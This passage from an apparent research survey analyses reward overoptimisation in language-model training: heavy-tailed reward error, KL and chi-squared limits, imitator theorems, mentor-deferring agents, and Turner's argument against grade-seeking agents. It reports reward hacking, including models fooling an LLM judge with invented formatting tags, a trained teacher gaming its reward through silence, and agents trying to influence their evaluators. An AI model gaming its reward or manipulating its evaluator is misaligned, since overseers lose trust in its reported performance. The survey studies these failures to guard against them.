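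### Two reward models with light tails

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for the random strings and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random strings had heavy tails.

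Since random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method developed for attacking language models. The highest-scoring string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting Llama's better answers would raise average reward far more for the same KL divergence.

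The search covered only a tiny part of the space, so worse strings may exist. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

The theorem also doesn't predict what training will find. It shows that harmful low-KL policies exist, but training might instead increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, and true reward might rise too. Kwa and colleagues worry more about cases where developers cap the KL divergence. Suppose a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once its average proxy reward is very high, lowering the quality of ordinary answers barely reduces that reward in relative terms, and it leaves more of the allowed KL divergence for exploiting errors.

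True reward can grow without limit when the error is light-tailed, but the theorem that shows this assumes the error is independent of the true reward. Overoptimisation still occurred in the OpenAI experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this was because the error and the true reward were dependent.

They give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers, since only these can have large errors. Under strong optimisation the expected true reward approaches 1, although much better answers exist. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers a very high score favours the best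 ones.)

### Later measurements

Newer reward models also seem to have light tails on ordinary answers. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) generated 5,000 completions from each of several partial solutions to mathematics problems and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was often lopsided, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

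The independence assumption fits the evidence much less well. Yano and colleagues used six leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores were often more spread out. This combination eventually makes best-of-n performance decline as n grows, even without heavy tails.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tail and spread of the proxy's error affect best-of-n. Suppose the true reward is either 0 or 1 and the proxy adds an independent error. A score of 20 then requires an error of 20 from a bad answer but only 19 from a good one. With a normal error, 19 is vastly more likely than 20, so the highest scores nearly always belong to good answers. With a double-exponential error, good answers have the same advantage at every high score, and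 true reward levels off. With a heavy-tailed error, errors of 19 and 20 are almost equally likely, so an extreme score gives almost no information about whether the answer is good, and true reward returns to its average. If the errors are normal but more widely spread among bad answers than good ones, strong selection can do worse than picking at random.

They also tested learned reward models on sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Failures in the tail were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test, one reward model scored 256 answers per mathematics problem but was not given the questions. Accuracy peaked at four draws and fell by 6 percentage points by 256 draws. When the question was included, accuracy peaked at 64 draws and showed no clear decline.

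In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if the true reward and the error are jointly normal, optimising the proxy drives the true reward up without limit, even when the two are correlated, as long as the true reward varies more than the error. This may not resolve the concern about dependence, because joint normality implies that the error has the same spread for good and bad answers, and the measurements by Yano and colleagues call that into question.

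Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which worse answers tend to have larger errors. Optimisation then drives the true reward to its minimum instead of its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier defined this as the strong Goodhart's law.

Reward scores that are light-tailed on ordinary answers may also become heavy-tailed once training starts to exploit the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it token strings without first converting them to text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail, and the Skywork score kept rising while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the two scores rose together and then levelled off.

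The experiment used the same penalty coefficient for every order. Since a policy's Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, the higher orders also had a stronger penalty, which may explain part of the difference. The second reward model is also only a rough stand-in for human judgement.

### Putting bounds on the proxy reward

A simple way to address catastrophic Goodhart is to limit how high the proxy reward can go. The KL penalty then caps probability ratios at exp(R/b), where R is the range of proxy rewards. With R/b = 10, the cap is 22,026, the same as our quantiliser's, so the one-in-a-billion disaster happens at most about 2 times in 100,000.

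This protection depends on keeping b fixed. If developers halve b to reach a target KL divergence, the cap rises to 485 million and the disaster could happen about a third of the time. The limit must also apply to each answer's reward separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting only the average reward makes the problem worse, because a policy that exploits a heavy tail can get close to the maximum with almost no KL divergence.

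Limiting the reward can itself introduce errors. A system that trades shares should account for rare, enormous gains and losses, and clipping its reward would remove the incentive to do so. Clipping does little damage where the score is only a rough guide. Researchers training systems on Atari games, for instance, routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

### An imitator and the person it imitates

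So far we have assumed that the reference policy rarely produces the disaster. In practice, the reference policy is usually a language model trained to predict what people write, and it may be less safe than the people it imitates. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a trained policy close to an imitator does not guarantee that it stays close to the people being imitated.

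KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two towns each within ten miles of a third are within twenty miles of each other. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and an imitator takes it once in a thousand times. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy that takes the action half the time has a divergence of 2.8 nats from the imitator, which is within many KL budgets. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because it does something the person never does.

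Training an imitator reduces the person's divergence from the imitator. The training strongly penalises the imitator for ruling out something the person does, but hardly penalises it for giving a small probability to something the person never does. An optimiser can then make that probability much larger.

### Events that have never happened before

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator must assign some probability to such possibilities. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a method that includes every computer program that could predict the person's actions. Each program gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as more data arrives. No real computer can carry out this method, but it represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

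The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted people well, and choose an event E that has never happened. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts the actions of a system that gets nearly the highest possible proxy reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, D. These extra bits describe E, the proxy reward, the level of reward to aim for and a search for a policy that reaches it. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−D) times that of the first program.
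3. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions about all the data. No amount of past data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. The same is true of every program in the mixture. When E finally happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a 2^(−D) share of its prediction to the reward-maximising behaviour. A policy that switches to this behaviour costs at most D bits of KL divergence, or about 0.69 × D nats, for the rest of the system's life.

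The penalty does not depend on how safely people behaved in the training data. More data helps only because simple events occur in it and are then no longer new, so the simplest remaining new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A stricter divergence does not solve this problem. The imitator gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−D), so that behaviour makes no sequence of actions more than 2^D times as likely as it is under the imitator. A quantiliser over whole futures with q = 2^(−D) could allow the same behaviour. Its guarantee would still hold, but the imitator does not give the disaster a very low probability.

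The theorem's implications depend heavily on the size of D. A total budget of 10 nats is only about 14 bits, too little to describe much. But small shifts at each token can add up to 5,000 nats over a thousand answers, enough to describe a program of about 900 bytes. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for long-running agents with a generous total budget than for a chatbot whose policy starts afresh with each short answer. The theorem shows only that a policy with nearly the highest proxy reward fits within the budget. To conclude that such a policy is dangerous, we have to assume that strong optimisation of the proxy is dangerous.

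### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether real imitators behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained a system to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, played the student and was also the teacher's reference policy. The teacher's reward was a separate model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

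The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5 out of 1. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The teacher used most of its KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence.

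A budget of 10 nats lets a trained policy always do something that the reference policy does in one of every 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict.

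They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the transcript from the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With the same total KL budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. A low KL divergence per token is therefore not evidence that the system has kept its usual behaviour.

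The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising strategies are usually simple, as the theorem also requires. Silence is simple whether or not other reward-maximising strategies are, and nobody knows how often silent teachers appear in Mixtral's training data.

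### A reference policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of programs that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those programs gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose one plausible program for predicting the person's behaviour gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cautious imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time. An ordinary mixture of the two programs would give the third action some probability, even though the first program gives it none.

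If the set contains the program that correctly describes the person, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person. A policy's KL divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so any limit on the second also applies to the first. The set can be chosen so that this holds with any desired probability below one. The imitator's requests for help also become rare over time.

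Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on this without a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible accounts. The KL limit also restricts how far the system can improve on the people it imitates.

### An agent that hands control to a mentor

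*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious because experience cannot rule out any outcome of a new event. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. After seeing good rewards, it expects more of them if it stays in familiar situations. It then has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a great deal.

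The agent normally takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, with later rewards counting for less. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI policy. It also follows a mentor at random times to learn what the mentors know, and these periods take up a shrinking share of its time.

The first theorem concerns capability. The number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor, out of the first T, grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this is 1 per cent of the first million steps and 0.1 per cent of the first billion.

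The second theorem gives a safety guarantee for any event E that a program can recognise from the record of actions and observations. If describing E takes K bits and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own optimisation will never cause E before a mentor has done so.

The proof resembles the one about imitators. One of the agent's models of the world matches all its experience but gives a reward of −L forever once E happens. Because E has never happened, the agent cannot rule this model out. Let w be the weight it gives to all such models. Its expected value after E is then at most 1 − (L + 1) × w, which is −1 or lower if L is large enough. The agent acts on its own only when it expects more than −1, so it never chooses an action that would complete E.

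The second theorem needs a large L, but the first, the capability theorem, gets weaker as L grows. If K + C is 20 bits, L has to be about a million, and each further bit doubles it. The proof of the capability theorem bounds the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls, and one term in that bound is 6 × (L + 1)² × T^(2/3). With L at a million, this term alone is larger than T until T passes about 2 × 10³⁸. The sum can never exceed T anyway, so the theorem gives no information before then. The agent might do much better than its guarantee, but nobody has tested it, and the exact version is impossible to compute.

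Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything simple to describe that its mentors cannot achieve. The mentors must be safe. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Ordinary testing cannot establish that a disaster has a probability as low as one in a billion under the reference policy, because developers would need about three billion answers without a single case to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Gui and colleagues similarly prove that no finite set of answers can guarantee that true reward under best-of-n will keep rising once n exceeds the size of the set. In one of their simulations, a heavy-tailed error still looked harmless at 512 draws, although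 true reward must eventually fall.

A targeted search can provide stronger evidence, because a language model gives the exact probability of any text. If the search finds a harmful answer with a very high proxy reward, developers can calculate how many nats it would take to make that answer common. If the number is small enough, the example would prove that the KL limit is inadequate for that reward model. Failing to find such an answer is weaker evidence that the limit is adequate, partly because thousands of different wordings may lead to the same disaster and their probabilities add up.

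Independence is easier to test. People could judge many high-scoring answers without seeing the scores, and researchers could then compare the spread of the errors among good and bad answers. The test would have to use policies that training had already optimised, because the attack on the Skywork model suggests that optimisation can change the tail.

Researchers could train imitators on demonstrators who, by design, never take a particular action, then measure how likely the imitators are to take it in situations unlike the training data. If that probability kept falling quickly with more data, the theorem about new events would matter less in practice. If it levelled off, developers could use it to estimate the total KL budget an optimiser would need to make the action common.

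## Whether a limit on optimisation can be measured and kept

A guarantee for a bounded optimiser is useful only if developers can tell whether a system is within the bound. The system also has to stay within it through further training, over repeated attempts at a task and when developers add new tools.

### The same KL figure under different methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, while in their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 10 nats is therefore generous for best-of-n, allowing about 60,000 draws, but may stop reinforcement learning early.

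Proxy reward was a better common scale in those experiments. At equal proxy reward, the two methods had fairly similar true reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. But this scale can also be misleading. In the thousand-answer example, best-of-10 had a higher true reward than exponential reweighting at the same proxy reward.

KL figures are hard to compare partly because they include every change in behaviour, whether or not it matters. Suppose a policy has two equally likely synonyms at each of 100 places in an answer, and learns always to use the first. Its KL divergence from the original policy is 69 nats, but the answer is no better or worse. If the reference policy takes some harmful action in one answer out of 1,000, making that action certain requires only 6.9 nats. A large KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of danger, and a small one is reassuring only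 if it is too small to make the harm in question likely.

Engineers who want stable training often care instead about the absolute change in a token's probability. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first becomes a hundred times as likely but hardly affects what the model writes, while the second changes by a much smaller factor and affects about a fifth of the model's choices at that point. The paper's training method therefore limits the absolute change in probability at each update, which made training more stable and efficient. This is the wrong limit for a guarantee about rare disasters, because a limit of 0.2 would let a token's probability go from one in a billion to one in five in a single update. Training is unlikely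 to do this, because it can reinforce only tokens that it samples, but the limit does not prevent it.

### Estimating the distance from samples

Developers can't sum the KL divergence over all possible answers, so they estimate it from a sample. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares several estimators. The simplest averages the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the sampled tokens. Another adds the inverse of the ratio to each log-ratio and subtracts one, which leaves the expected value unchanged but ensures the estimate is never negative.

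Both estimates are correct only if the samples come from the current policy, but training systems often reuse answers that a slightly older version wrote. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore reweights the second estimate to correct for the difference. Without this correction, the penalty could put far too much weight on tokens that were much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, which destabilised training.

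Even a correct estimator of divergence can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy except in one answer out of 10,000, which it makes 485 million times as likely as the reference policy does. This adds only 0.002 nats to the KL divergence but about 48,500 to the chi-squared divergence. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such answer, and the estimate of either divergence would then be close to zero. Because the chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to rare answers, limiting it gives better protection against rare disasters, but the limit is harder to verify by sampling. Best-of-n avoids this problem because the number of draws determines its cap on probability ratios, so developers only have to count the draws.

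### The route as well as the distance

Two policies at the same distance from the reference policy can differ greatly in quality, depending on how training reached them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows this with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy.

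In theory, each round of training multiplies every answer's probability by exp(proxy/b) and rescales. After k rounds the total factor is exp(k × proxy/b), the same as for a single run with a penalty of b/k. In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the two approaches reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a much higher true reward, as judged by a larger reward model. For a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62 to 78 per cent. Resets helped three of the four models tested and made almost no difference to the fourth. Gradually weakening an ordinary KL penalty to match gave only part of the benefit.

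Ackermann and colleagues think that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy, where a slight change to the policy makes the reward collapse. Training for longer between resets tends to move the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was also more accurate. Their second method, gradient regularisation, targets flat regions directly by subtracting a penalty from the training objective. The penalty is a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply proxy reward changes as the model's parameters change. They estimate the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, moving the parameters a tiny distance along it and computing the gradient again.

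They tested this on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward, one from a fixed rule that checked the final answer and the other from a small language model acting as judge. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
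| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation did best in all four settings. It also beat a KL penalty at three model sizes on general instructions, where the reward model was trained on another language model's preferences.

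The comparison is not decisive, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty for the mathematics experiments, and no model had more than 3 billion parameters. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which fits text well. They also warn that the method could favour a broad, flat region where the proxy is wrong. The method also puts no limit on distance, so a developer who replaced the KL penalty with it would have to measure the distance separately to use the KL or chi-squared guarantees.

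Gao and colleagues had noticed something similar. PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why.

### How limits add up

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and at each one picks at random from the top 10 per cent of its trusted distribution. An action can become ten times as likely at each step, so a whole sequence can become 10²⁰ times as likely, and the KL divergence is 20 × ln 10, or 46 nats. To keep whole sequences at most ten times as likely, the agent would have to sample from the top 89 per cent at every step, which would allow very little optimisation.

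A KL penalty on an agent also has to count every step in full. The penalty in *Advantage Matching* (2026) includes a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. If an agent diverges by 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 steps, the true total is 10 nats, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the penalty would count only about 1 nat.

Divergence from the original policy can grow even faster over repeated rounds of training. If proxy rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one round with b = 0.5 moves the policy 2 nats. If the reference is reset to the latest policy after each round, each policy is 2 nats from the previous one, but five rounds are equivalent to a single run with b = 0.1, which ends 50 nats from the original. When they analyse repeated RLHF, Gao and colleagues likewise assume that the square roots of the divergences add up, so k equal rounds produce k²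 times the divergence of one.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference of this kind to keep a model from suddenly collapsing into very short answers. Such a penalty limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

The same is true of the clipping in PPO and in GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent, before the system collects new answers. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises that fraction to 28 per cent. At that rate, a token's probability could rise from one in a billion to nearly one in 84 rounds, and DeepSeek-V3.2 trained for thousands of steps.

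### Search outside the training run

Optimisation continues after training if developers or users generate several answers and keep the best. Suppose a KL penalty guarantees that no answer becomes more than 148 times as likely as under the reference policy. Keeping the best of 16 answers from the trained model raises that limit to about 2,400 times. An agent that retries a task until its tests pass does a similar search, and the number of attempts may depend on how long the user will wait.

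If every training run obeys a cap, choosing among the runs uses up none of the distance allowed, because the chosen run obeys the cap too. But the choice weakens any argument that relies on what training usually produces. Suppose one run in 1,000 yields a model with a hidden flaw that also gives it the highest score. A developer who trains 50 models and releases the top scorer will release a flawed one about 5 per cent of the time. The measured curves for optimisers in use describe typical runs, so they would understate this risk.

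### KL penalties in current training

RLHF usually penalises divergence from the starting model, and so did the original version of GRPO. DAPO dropped the penalty in March 2025, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. To make the reward harder to exploit, it also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with 30 per cent with ordinary GRPO. The published breakdown of this gain does not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

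*UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty when training for very long reasoning, and *DeepTool* (2026) set it to zero when training a model to use tools. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. DeepSeek-V3.2 still has a KL penalty but varies its strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none sometimes worked better for mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026) describes clipping relative to the policy that generated the data when training its coding and search agents, which again limits only how fast the policy changes.

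The penalty is therefore optional in today's open reasoning models, particularly when a rule checks the answers. Outsiders often cannot tell what closed models use. DAPO's developers complained that reports on leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, concealed key details of training.

Dropping the penalty does harm with some rewards but not others. In the mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, it made almost no difference to the larger model when a rule checked the answers, but accuracy fell from 55.5 to 1.9 per cent with a judge that the model could fool. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that training without a penalty improved mathematics more, but the penalty better preserved factual accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A penalty does not fix a bad reward, either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026)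 rewarded models for their own certainty, and a KL penalty delayed the resulting collapse but did not prevent it.

The KL guarantees depend on the actual distance from the reference policy, so developers who drop the penalty can still use them if they measure that distance. But the distance may be too large for the guarantees to be useful. DAPO allows answers of up to 20,480 tokens, and at that length a shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to about 205 nats. If the proxy's error is sub-Gaussian with scale 0.2, the square-root bound lets the mean error rise by about 4. With rewards of only 1 and −1, the error cannot exceed 2, so the bound is useless. Any assurance must then come from the checker's accuracy.

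A single training run may also mix rewards of very different quality. DeepSeek-V3.2 combines reasoning, agent and alignment training in one stage. Rules supply the reward for reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model with written criteria supplies it for general tasks. These tasks all change the same parameters, so a loose limit on optimisation for mathematics could also affect how the model answers personal or medical questions. Developers would have to measure the distance on those questions too.

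### New tools and the share of quality that evaluation covers

Giving a system new tools can make it riskier without changing its KL divergence. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that evaluation will inevitably fall behind as the number of tools grows.

Their model comes from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure, and Baker showed in 1992 that pay based on an imperfect measure distorts effort. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. Evaluation covers only K of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 gives the influence of evaluation on the agent, and the rest of its motivation matches the designer's. For a quality with true weight w and reward weight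 r, the agent acts as if the weight were

λ × r + (1 − λ) × w if evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ) × w if not.

The qualities that evaluation misses lose the largest share of their true weight, so the agent puts too little effort into them. The distortion index for each quality is the agent's weight divided by the true weight. Developers can estimate it before release if they can list the qualities and work out how strongly the reward model responds to each. For example, if a reward model gives more weight to pleasing the user than people do, the index predicts flattery.

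For their second result, Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed fraction of tool pairs each add another because the agent can combine tools badly. The number of qualities then grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit.

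Wang and Huang's axiom about pairs of tools is open to doubt, although they intend their axioms to be undeniable. If each tool interacts with only about ten others, however many tools there are, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and the number of checks can grow at the same rate. Even if the axiom holds, the share of qualities that developers can check may not start to fall until there are many tools. For example, if a tenth of all pairs interact and developers can make five checks per tool, they can check every quality when there are 10 tools, 84 per cent when there are 100 and 10 per cent when there are 1,000.

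The step from falling coverage to worse hacking has a more serious gap. Wang and Huang say it follows from their first result, but that result only compares incomplete coverage with the ideal. With no coverage at all, every weight in their formula is (1 − λ) × w, so the agent's priorities are exactly right.

The table gives the percentage of achievable value lost in an example with ten equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ = 0.5.

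| Qualities evaluated | Loss if each has reward weight 1 | Loss if reward weights always total 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 44.5 |

In the first case the loss shrinks again once coverage is low, while in the second it keeps growing because the same total reward is concentrated on fewer and fewer qualities. Wang and Huang's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the total reward stays the same as coverage falls. This may well be realistic, since training usually optimises just as hard however little the reward covers, but they neither state nor prove it.

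They also consider the objection that one reward model could judge an agent's whole record at once. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so nearly all qualities go uncontrolled. But the designer's own objective in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent that maximised an accurate estimate of it would divide its effort correctly. A single score is therefore enough if it responds to each quality in the right proportion.

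Wang and Huang propose testing the theory by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether it does worse on qualities that nobody evaluates.

### Measuring again at each release

A natural reply to these problems is that no limit has to last forever. Developers can measure again before each release, with the current tools and policy, and set a new limit.

To check that a model stays within a limit on optimisation, developers need to keep the original reference policy and compare each new model with it, because comparing only with the previous release would miss the distance accumulated over earlier releases. They also need complete records of what agents do and fresh human judgements of the new model's answers, because the error on the old model's answers may no longer be representative. The measurements have to include the repeated sampling and retries that users will have. Someone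 must also be able to delay the release if the result is bad.

Another use of fresh judgements is to train a new reward model. But in Gao and colleagues' analysis, this retraining does not recover the part of each gain lost to ordinary noise in the scores.

Re-measurement works best for average quality. If each release is guaranteed to improve on the last, the improvements add up, and a bound on the total distance is unnecessary. But if the guarantee only limits how much worse each release can be than the last, the permitted losses add up too. A limit of 0.1 per release would allow a total loss of 1.0 over ten releases.

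Rare disasters are harder to catch in time. Suppose the original model causes a disaster once in a billion answers, and each release makes one ten times as likely. Testers check 3,000 answers before every release. The fifth release causes a disaster once in 10,000 answers, and the testers have only a 26 per cent chance of seeing one. They would probably notice at the sixth release, when the chance rises to 95 per cent. If people had used the fifth release for a billion answers by then, it would have caused about 100,000 disasters.

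The evaluation could also become less reliable as models improve. Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to assess than by doing it better. They have only a partial argument. If they are right, measurements would be least trustworthy for the most capable systems, and developers would need checks that the agent's output cannot influence.

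## Whether trained models seek out errors in their objective

Wang and Huang's conjecture concerns an agent that tries to influence its evaluator instead of doing its task. Training a model on a learned objective makes highly scored behaviour more likely, but it doesn't have to produce such an agent. The finished model may pursue the score, the task the score is meant to measure, or something else that went along with high scores in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead.

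An objective used to train a model is therefore different from one that the model pursues. KL limits and caps on probability ratios work the same way in both cases, because they depend only on how likely each output is. But if a deployed model searches for high scores, the scores have to be accurate for every plan it can think of, which is close to what the omnipotence test requires. If training has instead given the model the intended goal, the scores only had to be accurate for the behaviour that came up during training.

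### An agent that works for a grade

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in essays from 2022 (one written with Garrett Baker) that designers should not build agents whose aim is a high grade. In the designs Turner criticises, an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how good each one is, for instance how many diamonds it would produce. If the actor's only aim is a high grade, it looks for the plan the grader rates highest. Among a huge number of plans, that is likely to be one the grader badly overrates, so the actor ends up searching for ways to fool the grader even though nobody asked it to.

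The grader can be an actor's own idea of what some judge would say, rather than a separate program or person. Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One version of the child cares about working hard, and another cares about doing whatever the mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the gym, so the child spends less time working and more time at the gym. A far more intelligent version of this child would look for whatever argument or trick produces the highest rating.

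This is regressional Goodhart again, and Turner expects it even with simple goals such as picking flowers, because the weakness is in the grader, not the goal. Turner estimates about a 95 per cent chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a similarly intelligent actor, and about a 90 per cent chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

Turner's alternative is an agent that has acquired values, which are influences on its decisions that particular situations activate. An agent that values diamonds uses its planning ability to make diamonds. It has no reason to look for plans that exploit errors in its own concept of a diamond, and some reason to avoid them, since they would leave it with fewer diamonds. Other people could still deceive it, but it wouldn't help them. If that is right, designers don't need a grader that is correct about every plan, and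 Turner advises them to abandon schemes that require one.

The argument is about what an agent pursues once it is trained. Turner does not object to people giving grades during training, and expected that the usual training proposals would not produce agents that pursue grades.

### Replies from Shah and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a useful system's plans have to be very strongly selected, regardless of how the system thinks. The designers hope that the selection favours good outcomes, but their information about what is good may get distorted on its way into the system. A system that pursues grades then carries out plans that the grader overrates, and a system with acquired values carries out plans that suit slightly wrong values. Shah gives the example of a child who learned to value challenging work instead of hard work, and so enrols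 in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks.

Turner answered that values can be imperfect without disaster. If an agent loses one of the influences that make up its interest in diamonds, it may stop improving its plans in certain situations, but it won't create a world without diamonds. Shah agreed that values needn't be perfect but thought that a greater danger than missing pieces was an agent using all its planning ability to pursue the wrong value. Trainers may mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for producing them, and the agent may then come to value pictures. Or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with quartz. Shah also thought that graders needn't be perfect, as long as the agent can't find their errors.

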